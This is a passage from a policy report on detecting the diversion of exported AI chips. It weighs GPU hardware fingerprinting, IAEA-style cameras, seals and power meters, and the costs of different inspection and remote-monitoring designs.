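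Answering a timed challenge doesn't give anyone control over a chip, so the objection to the method itself is weak. It is more reasonable as a worry about future legislation. Infobae reports that Foster plans to propose a stricter bill next year, under which advanced chips would need a licence to operate and would have to check it before connecting.

Sources also disagree about cost and flexibility. The Standard says the act could create new compliance costs for Nvidia. The Heritage Foundation answers that companies could choose whichever method suits them, and CAIS Action Fund adds that on-site audits would work for data centres with no outside connection. However, the June text leaves that choice partly to the Secretary. Infobae, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, found timed replies to be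 the cheapest of the main options. If so, many companies would probably choose them even if they were free to use another method.

Nvidia disputes how much diversion there is to detect. In October it told MIT Technology Review that the diversion found by authorities and journalists was "a drop in the ocean" compared with the computing capacity China already has. The alleged cases that Epoch AI counted involve about 157,000 chips in total. Even if only half of those allegations are true, the chips would fill eleven of the 140 sites in the illustrative fleet.

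## Recognising individual chips by their physical fingerprint

Checking a chip's location by signal delay works only while the chip's key stays secret. Smugglers physically possess their chips, so they can take one to a laboratory and try to extract its key.

In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying the GPU by a hardware fingerprint instead of a key. The fingerprint is a pattern of small manufacturing differences. The transistors and wires in two chips of the same model are never quite identical, so parts of one chip run slightly faster or slower than the same parts of the other.

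### Enrolment and matching

An inspector or the chip's maker first measures the pattern and stores it in the baseline, a step called enrolment. Later, software measures the pattern again, calculates how much it differs from the stored one, and reports a match if the difference is below a set threshold. The software can wrongly accept a different chip (a false match) or wrongly reject the right one (a false non-match). A higher threshold causes more false matches and fewer false non-matches.

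One example of a physical fingerprint is the start-up pattern of SRAM, a type of computer memory. When the power comes on, each memory cell settles at 0 or 1, and most cells settle the same way every time because of tiny imbalances in their transistors. Wang, Selimis and colleagues (2020), in *Long-term Continuous Assessment of SRAM PUF and Source of Random Numbers*, recorded these patterns on 16 small circuit boards. Two readings from the same board differed in about 2.5 percent of cells, while readings from different boards differed in about 47 percent. A threshold of 20 percent would have told all the boards apart.

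The GPU studies measure speed instead, which software can do on chips that are already in use.

### Timing the memory inside a GPU

Alpay and Başaran (2026), in *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40*, fingerprinted a data centre GPU with 142 processing cores, which share a pool of fast memory called the L2 cache. Their program had one core at a time fetch data from the cache, finishing each fetch before starting the next, so that no other traffic affected the timing. They tested every core on 256 memory addresses. A fetch took about 222 to 339 clock cycles (a cycle is 0.4 billionths of a second), depending on the core and on which part of the cache held the data. Repeat measurements typically varied by less than 0.01 cycles.

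The researchers then measured a second L40. Its average delay was almost the same, 277.8 cycles against 277.5, but the pattern across the cores differed. The correlation between the two maps was only 0.63, where 1 would mean the same pattern. A program trained on readings from both chips told them apart every time.

This shows that two L40s can have clearly different fingerprints, but not how often two would have similar ones. The chips also ran different versions of the driver (the software that controls the GPU) on different host computers, so software may account for some of the difference.

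Alpay and Başaran think the most likely cause is manufacturing variation combined with the pattern of disabled cores. The L40's design has 144 cores, of which 142 are switched on. If the choice of disabled cores were the only cause, there would be at most 10,296 possible fingerprints, and a fleet of a million L40s would have an average of about 97 chips per fingerprint. Manufacturing variation presumably adds much more variety, but a test of two chips isn't enough to measure how much.

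The method may also need changes for the H100, the chip in the $120 million Malaysian order. Alpay and Başaran cite earlier measurements in which the H100's cores had roughly equal average delays and differed only in their delays to particular parts of the memory. Its fingerprint would probably need the whole map of delays, not an average for each core.

### Why a perfect score in a small test proves little

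Tee and Happel report that their method re-identified GPUs with up to 100 percent accuracy in small-scale tests. This is a good reason to test it on more chips, but "up to" describes the best result, and even a perfect score provides little evidence about rare mistakes when there are few chips to confuse.

A test that compares each of ten chips with all the others covers 45 pairs. Even if the software confuses none of them, the true false-match rate could be as high as 6 percent (the upper limit at 95 percent confidence, treating the pairs as independent). Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million pairs without a mistake. That would require roughly 2,450 chips, about a third of the chips at one illustrative site.

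The best evidence on larger groups comes from research on web browsers. *DRAWNAPART* (Laor, Mehanna and colleagues, 2022) identified computers by having a web page time small drawing tasks on different parts of the GPU. Among ten desktop computers with the same model of Nvidia GPU, the method picked the right one 95.8 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. Among 23 identical computers with an Intel GPU, the best result was 63.7 percent.

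They also collected about 370,000 fingerprints from 2,550 volunteers' devices over seven months. In the hardest test, the software was given between one and ten sets of readings from each device and then had to identify which device later readings came from. Its top match was correct only 5 to 9 percent of the time, which is over a hundred times better than chance but too unreliable to support an accusation of smuggling.

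A regulator should do better than this, because its program could run directly on an idle chip for several minutes, while a web page has to work quickly, with restricted access to the GPU and while sharing the device with whatever else the user is running. However, the volunteers had many different GPU models, which should have made their devices easier to tell apart than a warehouse of identical H100s.

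### Checking one identity or searching a registry

Whether a fingerprint is good enough depends on how many stored patterns the software compares it with. In a one-to-one check, the chip claims an identity, and the software compares its fingerprint with the one stored under that serial number. In a one-to-many search, the chip's identity is unknown, and the software looks through the whole registry. If the false-match rate per comparison is f and the registry holds N other chips, the expected number of false matches is

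N × f

| Comparison | Expected false matches if f is one in 10,000 | Expected false matches if f is one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| One claimed identity | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| All 7,100 chips at one site | 0.71 | 0.007 |
| The whole fleet of one million | 100 | 1 |

Even with a false match rate of one in a million, a search of the whole fleet has about a 63 percent chance of returning at least one false match. If customs officers in Hong Kong seized a GPU with its serial number scraped off, the search might return both the company that diverted the chip and an innocent one. Investigators could narrow the search by chip model and shipping date, but they should treat a match as a lead rather than proof.

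Routine monitoring only has to compare each chip's fingerprint with the one on record for that chip, because every registered chip reports an identity. Even a mediocre fingerprint would be useful for this. Suppose a smuggler copies the keys of 2,400 chips and uses a few GPUs left on site to answer for all of them. If the software wrongly accepted 1 percent of these answers, about 24 false identities would pass and the rest would fail. The regulator could also notice that hundreds of supposedly different chips had the same fingerprint.

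False non-matches would cause more trouble. If genuine chips failed only one check in a thousand, weekly checks of the illustrative fleet would still reject about 1,000 of them a week. A repeat reading would clear random errors but not those caused by a software update. The regulator should therefore look at how many chips fail at each site. At this rate, about seven failures among 7,100 chips would be normal, but several hundred would need an explanation.

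### Tying the fingerprint to a place

A prototype certificate for people who rent cloud GPUs combines a map of memory delays with network timing. In one test, measurements from 169 public points on the internet placed a server with Nvidia's B200 chip within 44 km of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 decoy locations. The memory map was also stable, with a median jitter of 0.09 cycles during six hours at full load on an RTX 5090, a consumer GPU. The software distinguished two chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation every time, but they were different products, so this was an easier test than the one with two L40s.

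Putting both measurements in one certificate doesn't prove that the same machine produced them. Unlike a customer who rents a GPU and runs the measuring program to get an honest answer, a smuggler controls the machine and wants a false one. The smuggler could record a chip's fingerprint before moving it, then have another computer send the stored numbers. The regulator can ask for different parts of the map each time, but that helps only if the smuggler hasn't recorded them all. Alpay and Başaran found that a simple formula reproduces 98 percent of the variation in the L40's map, so an imitator might not need a complete recording, though they didn't test deliberate imitation.

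Measuring a chip's fingerprint would take too long to do while a landmark server waits for the reply. Based on the L40's figures, the researchers' standard short fingerprint needs about 130 milliseconds, which would add 13,000 km to the distance limit. Their fastest version needs about 16 milliseconds, which would add 1,600 km. The regulator could subtract the usual measuring time only if no computer could answer sooner, but looking up a stored fingerprint is much faster than measuring one.

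For now, fingerprints would probably work best during a site inspection. An inspector who starts the server from a trusted disk and runs the test in person has much less reason to worry that the response comes from a distant computer or was stored in advance. The fingerprint could then show that a working GPU is not the one in the baseline, even if it has the right sticker and a copied key. It couldn't identify a GPU that no longer works.

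### Heat, updates, repairs and age

A GPU in a data centre may run for years through changes in temperature, workload and software. Alpay and Başaran kept their first L40 at full load for an hour, at 63 °C, and the average delay for each core drifted by at most 0.08 cycles, but finer details changed. They had trained a program to recognise individual cores using readings from an idle chip, and it was right only 8.5 percent of the time when the chip was busy. After training on readings from the busy chip, it was right 91.4 percent of the time. Recognising a core is a different task from recognising a chip, but the result is a good reason to enrol each chip both idle and under load.

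Restarts and updates reduced accuracy more in the browser study. Laor and colleagues could tell apart the computers in one group of ten with 93 percent accuracy, but with only about 50 percent accuracy in a test after rebooting them. In another test, updating Chrome to a new major version cut accuracy from around 90 to 60 percent, and training on readings from several versions restored it. A GPU driver update could have a similar effect on thousands of chips at once. Measuring the chips just before and after the update would help, as long as the gap was too short for anyone to swap them.

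When the same researchers swapped the processors of two computers, the fingerprints moved with the processors. A GPU should therefore remain recognisable in a different server. Two computers are too few to confirm this, and a repair that replaces a GPU's cooling or power supply might change its speed in ways this test didn't cover.

The evidence on ageing comes from chips much simpler than GPUs. Over two years, Wang and colleagues found that the mismatch between a board's start-up pattern and its first reading rose from 2.49 to 2.97 percent, while the boards remained as different from one another as before. The change is reassuringly small, but the boards stayed at room temperature and the researchers worked for a company that sells this kind of technology. GPU delays might age differently from memory cells, especially after years of heavy use.

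### Who would record the fingerprints

Chip makers are in the best position to record these fingerprints. They could measure each GPU during factory testing, at several temperatures and workloads, and give BIS the result with the serial number. Every exported chip would then have a fingerprint on file, even if it never reached a data centre. The makers would also need to keep the measuring program working with each new driver and check that factory readings still match once the chip is in a customer's server.

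Chip makers could also add a physically unclonable function to future designs, though this would not help with chips already in use. This is a circuit that turns manufacturing differences into a response to a challenge. According to *Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity* (2026), these circuits amplify random differences and suppress noise, and their responses exist only while the circuit is running. A smuggler would therefore have no permanently stored secret to extract.

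For those, inspectors or auditors would have to enrol the chips on site. Measuring the full L40 map takes a little over two minutes per chip, or about 260 chip-hours at an illustrative site. The servers could all run the test at once, so it might fit into a planned maintenance shutdown. Making sure that each result comes from the right chip is harder. An inspector could watch a random sample of servers run the test from a trusted disk and compare the results with those the operator submitted. Someone would also have to enrol the roughly 4,500 replacement chips that the illustrative fleet receives each year.

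Storing the results would be cheap. A full map of an L40 has about 36,000 numbers, so maps for a million chips would fit on one ordinary hard disk. BIS would have to guard that disk closely, because anyone who stole the maps could use them to imitate the chips.

Before paying for fingerprinting across a whole fleet, a regulator could record the fingerprints of a few thousand GPUs of the same model at one or two data centres and measure them again over a year of normal use. The pilot should include driver updates, restarts and repairs, and a separate team should try to imitate some of the chips.

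## Cameras, seals and power meters at the site, and what nuclear inspectors learned from them

Signal timing and fingerprinting work only on chips that are switched on. Cameras and seals can also protect chips that are switched off or in storage, and a power meter can measure a whole building without communicating with any chip. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that governments don't divert nuclear material to weapons, has used cameras and seals for decades.

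### How the IAEA keeps track between visits

Between visits, the IAEA tries to maintain continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record showing that nothing has changed since an inspector last checked. For example, when a power station moves spent fuel into a storage cask, an inspector verifies the fuel, the operator closes the cask, and the inspector attaches a seal to the lid. A camera records the storage hall. If the seal is intact at the next visit and the footage shows nothing unusual, the inspector can rely on the original count without reopening the cask. The inspector may have to measure the fuel again if the seal is broken.

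A seal is very hard to open and reclose without leaving a trace, though it doesn't keep anyone out. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes a new type that inspectors can check on the spot, so they send fewer seals back to headquarters. The cameras sit in housings that show signs of tampering if opened.

When one hall holds many casks, a laser curtain can replace the individual seals. Laser scanners detect anything that crosses a virtual boundary around the casks, and video cameras show what it was. By the end of 2024, the IAEA had installed laser curtains at five facilities in four countries.

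### The people and equipment involved

In 2023 the IAEA was responsible for 1,367 nuclear facilities and other locations. The table compares its work that year with IAEA figures for 2022.

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Verifications in the field | 2,975 | 3,136 |
| Days in the field | 14,066 | 14,302 |
| Surveillance cameras | 1,414 | 1,376 |
| Seals verified | 25,600 | 26,000 |
| Facilities monitored remotely | 159 | 165 |
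| Safeguards staff | 858 | 848 |
| Regular budget | €152 million | €162 million |
| Extra contributions | €26 million | €28 million |

The 2023 figures work out at 2.3 verifications per location and about 4.6 days per verification. According to an undated IAEA brochure, the agency has a core group of over 275 inspectors, who would each spend about 52 days a year in the field if they did all the fieldwork. The workload changed little in 2024, when the IAEA made over 3,150 verifications at more than 1,380 locations.

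With remote data transmission, inspectors don't have to collect data at each facility and can spot failing equipment sooner. The IAEA's 2025 report doesn't estimate how many inspector days this saves, and the saving can't be worked out from the table. The average verification took 4.7 days in 2022 and 4.6 in 2023, but only six more facilities had remote monitoring, and a different mix of sites could easily explain such a small change.

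Remote monitoring also creates work, because someone has to review the images. In *FatCat*, Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues (2026) expect the growing volume of surveillance data to keep straining the IAEA's resources. The IAEA has approved image-recognition software at seven facilities in Canada and reports that the software has substantially reduced reviewing time. Images from data centres would probably be harder to review than those from nuclear stores, because technicians walk around data centres every day.

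### When equipment fails or access ends

The IAEA reports that its surveillance, measurement and electronic sealing systems were more than 99.9 percent available in the year to June 2025. It calculates availability from the number of failures per use, so the figure doesn't show how long each failure lasted.

Even this failure rate would create a lot of follow-up work for a chip regulator. With ten cameras at each of the 140 sites in the illustrative fleet, the regulator would have 1,400 cameras, about as many as the IAEA has worldwide. If it checked each camera once a day and one check in a thousand failed, it would have about 510 failures a year to explain, more than the 331 false flags from the k = 2 timing rule. Covering each area with two cameras would help when one breaks, but a power cut could stop both.

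In *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026), the IAEA asks governments and other partners to help it detect breaches of unattended systems faster and track casks in transit without an inspector present. It also wants cameras that cope better with different climates. Its safeguards department has about 55,600 items of equipment, which cost over €259 million, and expects that from the late 2020s replacements will require more money than it has historically received.

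Losing access to a site is worse for inspectors than losing a camera there. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2009 and restarted work on uranium enrichment and plutonium within a few years. Georgia Tech's *This travel case holds a toolkit containing equipment for inspecting nuclear facilities* explains that outsiders now depend on satellite images, airborne particles and seismic data. The IAEA stopped verification in Iran when military attacks began in June 2025 and withdrew its inspectors for their safety (IAEA, 2026). All its fieldwork there stopped again in February 2026, its head told the governing board that June.

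Remote equipment can help when inspectors can't travel but the operator still cooperates. In Ukraine, the IAEA has used it to maintain continuity of knowledge at facilities that inspectors had difficulty reaching. But an operator that wants to hide something can disconnect the equipment, so a chip regulator should send someone quickly when a site's video feed stops without a good explanation. After a long gap, inspectors would need to check the chips again, because new footage can't show whether someone swapped them during the gap.

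### The programme that inspectors missed in Iraq

Cameras and seals can work perfectly at declared sites while a government builds a bomb somewhere else. In the 1980s, the IAEA concentrated on the facilities that governments declared to it. Avellar and Grunewald write that this focus contributed to the agency's failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. Baker writes that Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite the inspections, and that the same system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities.

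The failure in Iraq persuaded governments to accept much more intrusive checks. By June 2025, 144 countries had brought into force additional protocols, which make it easier for inspectors to investigate suspicious sites. Baker explains that the IAEA often learns about such sites from national intelligence agencies. The IAEA also analyses how each country could obtain material for a weapon and how long each route would take, then concentrates on the shortest routes and the most sensitive material. It has applied the latest version of this method to 45 countries, and in almost all of them the expected number of field checks stayed the same or fell.

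Baker finds no known major failures in the strongest nuclear inspection systems. This is encouraging, but those systems have faced at most a few known attempts at serious violations.

A baseline-and-audit scheme could repeat the mistake made in Iraq, because its readings cover only registered chips. Every exported chip therefore needs a deadline for recording its baseline, and the regulator should compare the chips exported to each country with the baselines recorded there.

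Counting chips from the factory onwards is probably easier than searching for secret data centres. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) favour counting because few companies make AI chips, while developers are getting better at training one model across many smaller sites. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) also propose searching customs data for places that import far more AI hardware than their declared data centres need.

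Tips from insiders could reveal chips that never appeared in any record. For example, a warehouse worker who has packed 300 servers into unmarked boxes may know about chips that cameras at declared sites would not show. Wasil and colleagues suggest paying whistleblowers, as the US securities regulator does by giving them 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties.

### Cameras on racks and doors

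The simplest version of nuclear-style monitoring needs no change to the chips. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors count the chips and install security cameras, mainly to check that the declared chips don't leave the data centres. They think governments could start immediately if they had access.

If each rack holds four eight-chip servers, an illustrative site has about 220 racks. Cameras above the aisles would show someone pulling a server out, but a technician's back could hide the removal of a single GPU. Cameras on the exits would need to cover far fewer places. They would also be good at detecting the removal of whole servers, which weigh roughly 130 kg each and usually leave on a trolley. The $120 million order in Malaysia would have filled about 300 servers, and moving all of them through a loading bay would be hard to miss, although someone could carry a single GPU out in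 a backpack.

Routine maintenance makes the footage harder to interpret, because technicians carry out failed parts and suppliers collect whole servers for repair. The regulator could require the operator to record each departure in advance, with serial numbers, and could then compare the records with the door footage. The regulator should query any box that leaves without a matching entry and any server sent for repair that never comes back.

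A laser curtain works best where people rarely need to go. In a busy server room it would detect technicians all day, but it could protect a storeroom of spare GPUs or a loading bay at night. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using one alongside video because a smuggler would then have to defeat two kinds of sensor.

They also recommend cameras that hold a cryptographic certificate proving which device recorded the footage. Each camera should be in view of at least one other, so that anyone covering or moving it gets recorded. Ideally, data centres would use the same cameras as the IAEA, but these aren't commercially available. Avellar and Grunewald identify one commercial model with the right certificates, though they couldn't confirm that it adds the time and location to its footage.

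### Seals on server cases

An inspector could seal each server after checking its GPUs. An intact seal at the next visit would be good evidence that nobody had swapped them, and checking the seal would take much less time than opening the case. But a server can leave the building with its seal intact, so seals don't replace cameras or a count of the servers.

The illustrative fleet has 125,000 servers, nearly five times the number of seals the IAEA verified in 2023. Sealing whole racks of four servers would reduce the number of seals needed to about 31,000, but technicians would have to break a rack's seal to repair any server in it.

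Replacing GPUs alone would break up to 32 seals a year at each site, or about 4,500 across the fleet. Repairs to fans, disks and network cards would add more. If broken seals become routine, an operator can steal a GPU and blame the broken seal on a repair. Sealing only the compartment that holds the GPUs would avoid many of these breaks.

For the remaining repairs, the operator could open the server in front of a camera, attach a new numbered seal and keep the old one for the inspector. Electronic seals that record when they are opened would make it easier to match each opening to a repair. The new GPU should also attest before the operator closes the case, because otherwise a dummy might be sealed inside.

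### Video tours directed by an inspector

Fixed cameras show what happens between visits. During a live video tour, the site's staff carry the camera, and an inspector can look more closely at anything suspicious. A tour also requires no permanent equipment in the building.

A tour is most informative when the inspector chooses the servers and asks the staff to do something to them. For example, the inspector could repeat the restart check from installation day, this time having the staff unplug a server on camera and confirming that its eight chips stop replying to the landmark server.

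An accomplice could listen to the call and unplug the genuine server at another location. The reply times would limit how far away that server could be, so this trick would be hard to use for chips already in China. A smuggler could still use it to hide a move across the city.

Secure video doesn't help much if the scene is staged, because a certified camera will produce authentic footage of convincing dummies. The replicas in the Super Micro case were allegedly good enough for photographs and video. The people on screen may also be part of the deception. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, one defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that companies submit their representatives' names and credentials in advance so that inspectors can check them.

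Synthetic video causes a different problem, because there may be no real scene at all. If the camera signs its footage and the inspector controls an encrypted connection, another feed is harder to substitute along the way, but someone could still point the certified camera at a screen. A fixed camera that showed the guide walking through the building would help rule this out.

Unpredictable instructions also make deception harder, because software faking the video would have to show the right rack opening within seconds. This will probably become easier to fake as video generation improves. If a site has a large unexplained loss, the regulator should send an inspector even if the video looks convincing.

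### What a power meter can detect

AI servers use so much electricity that removing many of them should show up on the site's meter. Nvidia lists a maximum of 10.2 kilowatts for its eight-GPU H100 server, or about 1.3 kilowatts per chip. An illustrative site with 7,100 chips would therefore need about 9 megawatts at full load, excluding cooling.

Servers rarely all run at full load. Suppose the site's weekly average power use is 70 percent of its maximum, or 6.3 megawatts, and typically varies by 5 percent as customers come and go. Removing 1 percent of the chips would lower the average by 0.06 megawatts, about a fifth of the normal variation, while removing a quarter would lower it by 1.6 megawatts, five times the normal variation.

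In a test at agreed full load, the operator would instead run the same demanding program on every chip for perhaps ten minutes. Customers' changing workloads would no longer affect the reading, although temperature and broken servers still would. If the remaining variation were 1 percent, the test could detect much smaller losses. The table uses the k = 3 flagging rule and assumes that the variation follows a bell curve.

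| Chips removed | Chance that one ordinary weekly reading detects it | Chance that one full-load test detects it |
|---|---|---|
| 71 (1%) | 0.3% | 2% |
| 355 (5%) | 2% | 98% |
| 710 (10%) | 16% | Almost 100% |
| 1,775 (25%) | 98% | Almost 100% |

The chance that an ordinary reading flags a 1 percent loss is barely higher than the false-alarm rate of 0.27 percent. The full-load test isn't much better at detecting such a small loss, but it would very likely detect a 5 percent loss.

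The operator could also hide a large removal from the ordinary meter by using the remaining chips more. After removing a quarter, it could keep the total at 6.3 megawatts by raising the rest from 70 to 93 percent of their maximum. A full-load test would reveal the removal, provided the chips were at their maximum when the inspector recorded the baseline. If the operator had secretly limited them to 80 percent that day, it could later remove a fifth of them, lift the limit and produce the same reading.

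Electric heaters would be an even easier way to cheat. About 1,100 two-kilowatt heaters could draw as much power as a quarter of the chips. The regulator should therefore make the chips solve a problem during the test and time how long they take. If a problem takes the whole site ten minutes, three-quarters of the chips would need more than 13 minutes. Reply times could also help the regulator check that the operator wasn't borrowing chips in another country.

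Meters on individual racks would make small losses easier to find. At full load, a rack of four servers would use about 41 kilowatts, and removing one server would reduce this to about 31. Many data centres already measure power at each rack, but the operator owns those meters, so a regulator would need to protect them from tampering.

Wasil and colleagues also consider energy monitoring coarse. They use it to estimate how much computing a facility does, and warn that it may reveal only large violations. A data centre could hide its consumption, for example by operating inside a power plant. Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to tell from power use what kind of work chips are doing if a well-resourced government wanted to hide it. Checking for missing chips is easier, since the regulator can choose what work the chips at the site do during the test.

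A site's electricity supply can expose some false claims without a baseline. For example, a building with a 5-megawatt connection can't run 7,100 H100s at full load. Avellar and Grunewald similarly argue that if a building is too small for the chips that are supposed to be there, an inspector has reason to suspect a violation even without a list of serial numbers. For Megaspeed, reported imports and Nvidia's catalogue differ by 50,000 GPUs, which would draw about 64 megawatts if they were H100s in similar servers. A difference that large should show up in electricity records if the missing chips were supposed to be running at known sites.

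### Where the nuclear comparison fails

A loaded storage cask can weigh over 100 tonnes, requires a crane to move, and may stay in the same place for decades. A GPU is small enough to carry, and its owner may replace it within a few years. Seals and laser curtains work well for casks largely because people have few innocent reasons to touch a cask, whereas data centre staff have innocent reasons to handle GPUs every week.

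Nuclear material also emits radiation, which inspectors can often measure without opening its container. It can leave traces that reveal secret work long afterwards, and the IAEA collected 600 environmental samples in 2023 to look for them. A boxed GPU emits nothing useful to inspectors, and a dust sample won't show that it was in a warehouse once smugglers have removed it.

Chip diversion can also happen much faster than building a bomb. The IAEA counts a route to weapon material as near-term if it would take two years or less. A smuggled server could start training models as soon as someone in China plugs it in, so noticing the loss a year later would be of little use. The regulator therefore needs either more frequent visits than the IAEA's average of 2.3 a year per location, or remote readings it can trust between visits.

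The other large difference is ownership. The IAEA works under agreements with 191 countries, and national authorities keep their own nuclear accounts and help it get access. A chip regulator would often deal with a private company whose customers don't want cameras near their servers. Most governments also expect to deal with the IAEA for decades, which gives them some reason to cooperate. A shell company may exist for only a few months, and can close before an inspector arrives to investigate a camera failure.

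## What visits and remote monitoring cost, in money and staff

A regulator could monitor the illustrative fleet of one million chips at 140 sites in three ways. It could send auditors on random visits without taking remote readings. It could take remote readings and visit only the sites they flag. Or it could combine remote readings with fewer random visits.

Aarne and Grunewald estimate that relying on random visits alone would take 840 visits a year and cost $2.5 million, or about $3,000 each. Remote readings need landmark servers, which Avellar and Grunewald estimate would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. With the k = 3 timing rule, the readings would also produce about 20 false flags a year. If the mixed design adds 20 random visits a month to the visits that check these flags, it would need about 260 visits a year.

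| | Random visits only | Readings, with visits only after a flag | Mixed design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits a year | 840 | 20 | 260 |
| Cost of visits | $2.5 million | $0.06 million | $0.8 million |
| Cost of landmark servers | None | $2.5–12.5 million | $2.5–12.5 million |
| Total cost a year | $2.5 million | $2.6–12.6 million | $3.3–13.3 million |
| Average time to detect a move that changes the readings | 2 months | About a week | About a week |
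| Average time to detect a diversion hidden from the readings | 2 months | 7 years, by luck | 7 months |

For a fleet of this size, random visits alone cost the least, but only slightly less than the next cheapest design if the landmark servers cost $2.5 million. The designs with remote readings would also need about three more visits a year, costing $9,000 in total, to sites that had actually diverted chips.

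The extra money pays for faster detection. Weekly readings would catch most moves within a week or two, while auditors visiting at random would take two months on average. But if auditors visited only flagged sites, an operator who could keep the readings normal would get a visit only after a false alarm, which happens at the average site once every seven years.

### The diversions each design misses

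The designs also differ in how well they catch the four ways for chips to go missing.

| What happens | Random visits only | Readings, with visits only after a flag | Mixed design |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chips never arrive | Caught if auditors visit the delivery address | Caught if BIS enforces a deadline for recording the baseline | Caught either way |
| All the chips leave the site | Caught, but often after the company has closed | Caught within a week or two | Caught within a week or two |
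| Some of the chips leave | Caught by counting servers | Caught when chips stop replying, unless another machine answers for them | Same, with a random visit as a second chance |
| Dummies replace the chips | Depends on how many chips the auditor examines | Missed if the dummies are in the baseline or the smuggler has copied the keys | Same, with a random visit as a second chance |

Random visits can in principle catch all four, but they are slow. In the $120 million Malaysian case, an auditor who arrived two months after the GPUs left would have found an empty room and perhaps nobody to question.

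Dummies are the hardest case for the mixed design. Suppose an operator has replaced 1 percent of a site's chips with dummies and can fake the remote readings. If auditors examine 290 chips on each visit, random visits alone have a 94 percent chance of finding a dummy within six months, compared with 56 percent for the mixed design. If they examine only 30 chips, the chances fall to 54 and 20 percent respectively.

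Both designs that use remote readings would also need regular visits to data centres with no outside connection. Visiting ten such sites six times a year would add 60 visits a year, costing $180,000.

All three designs depend on BIS knowing where the chips should be. If a smuggler buys servers inside the United States and ships them abroad under a false description, BIS has no delivery address to add to the visit list and sees no missed deadline for a baseline.

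### What a visit really costs

Even as an upper bound, $3,000 seems low for a visit that includes travel, an inspection and a written report.

Staffing proposals for BIS give a rough idea of what enforcement staff cost. *Improved Export Controls Enforcement Technology Needed for U.S. National Security*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS soon after the October 2022 chip controls, recommended 48 more enforcement positions at $18.4 million a year, or about $383,000 each. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* reports that BIS's 2027 budget request includes $151.9 million for 290 special agents and about 40 more export control officers, or about $460,000 each. The whole request is for $450 million and 1,077 positions, an average of about $418,000 each, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*.

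These averages probably include offices, equipment and travel as well as pay, and most of the positions are not for inspectors abroad. But they are close enough to suggest a cost of about $400,000 a year per person. At that rate, an export control officer who makes 135 checks a year would cost about $3,000 per check, the same as the estimate for an audit.

The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because many BIS checks must be simpler than checking 7,100 chips. At $400,000 a year and 220 working days, each day costs about $1,800, so $3,000 pays for less than two days.

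Two inspectors who each spent three days on a visit, including travel time and writing the report, would cost about $11,000 before air fares. Opening 250 servers to look for dummies would cost about $9,500 in labour. A private firm with staff in Kuala Lumpur would probably charge less than this, so $10,000 is a reasonable figure for a more expensive visit.

The cost could be even higher. The IAEA's 2023 safeguards budget, including extra contributions, was €190 million, or about €61,000 for each of its 3,136 field verifications. That money also pays for cameras, seals and analysis at headquarters, so the average isn't the price of a visit, but it shows how much an inspectorate can spend on other work.

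The table compares the total annual cost of the three designs at $3,000 and $10,000 a visit.

| Cost of a visit | Cost of landmark servers | Random visits only | Readings, with visits only after a flag | Mixed design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | $2.5 million | $2.5 million | $2.6 million | $3.3 million |
| $3,000 | $12.5 million | $2.5 million | $12.6 million | $13.3 million |
| $10,000 | $2.5 million | $8.4 million | $2.7 million | $5.1 million |
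| $10,000 | $12.5 million | $8.4 million | $12.7 million | $15.1 million |

If each visit costs $10,000, random visits alone become the most expensive design with cheap landmark servers, but remain the least expensive if the servers cost $12.5 million. For one million chips, the mixed design is cheaper than random visits alone once a visit costs more than about $4,300 with the cheaper servers, or $21,600 with the $12.5 million servers.

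### How large a fleet would justify the servers

The comparison changes as the fleet grows, because more sites need more visits but may not need more landmark servers. For a fleet of N million chips, let c be the cost of a visit and L the yearly cost of the servers. Random visits alone cost 840cN, and the mixed design costs 260cN + L. The two are equal when

N = L / 580c

At $3,000 a visit, the mixed design becomes cheaper than random visits alone above about 1.4 million chips if the servers cost $2.5 million, and above about 7.2 million if they cost $12.5 million. With ten million chips, random visits alone would cost about $25 million a year, and the mixed design about $10 million to $20 million. At $10,000 a visit, the break-even point falls to between 0.4 and 2.2 million chips, depending on the cost of the servers.

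A fleet of several million is not far-fetched, given that the Commerce Department approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers alone.

But the formula assumes that the number of sites grows in proportion to the number of chips. If ten million chips went into 140 very large data centres, auditors could still visit each one six times a year with 840 visits. Each visit might take longer, but the mixed design would still save 580 visits rather than ten times as many. It is therefore safer to state the break-even point in sites, as roughly 200 to 1,000 at $3,000 a visit.

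In the formula, the servers' cost is also fixed, however large the fleet is. This is plausible for the computers, since the number of landmarks depends mainly on how many regions they must cover, but less plausible for the staff who investigate strange results. If half the cost grew with the fleet, the break-even point would rise to about 2.6 million chips on the low estimate. On the high estimate, the mixed design would never become cheaper at $3,000 a visit.

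The cost of the landmark servers affects how the designs rank on cost more than any other input. The highest estimate of that cost is nearly 140 times the lowest, while the higher price for a visit is about three times the lower. Three dozen landmarks would cost only $90,000 to $270,000 a year on IAPS's earlier figures. The mixed design would then cost about $1 million a year for one million chips, less than half as much as random visits alone. Before choosing a design on cost, a regulator should ask chip makers for separate prices for servers, security and staff.

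### What fewer random visits give up

The mixed design saves money by cutting random visits from 70 a month to 20. In six months, auditors would make 120 random visits to 140 sites, an average of 0.86 per site. A given site would have a 1 − e^(−0.86), or about 58 percent, chance of at least one visit in that time, compared with 95 percent at 70 visits a month. These are also the chances of detecting a diversion at that site, assuming a visit would reveal it. The table shows other choices, and its costs include the 20 visits made after false flags.

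| Random visits a month | Chance of visiting a site within six months | Average wait for a visit | Cost of all visits a year, at $3,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
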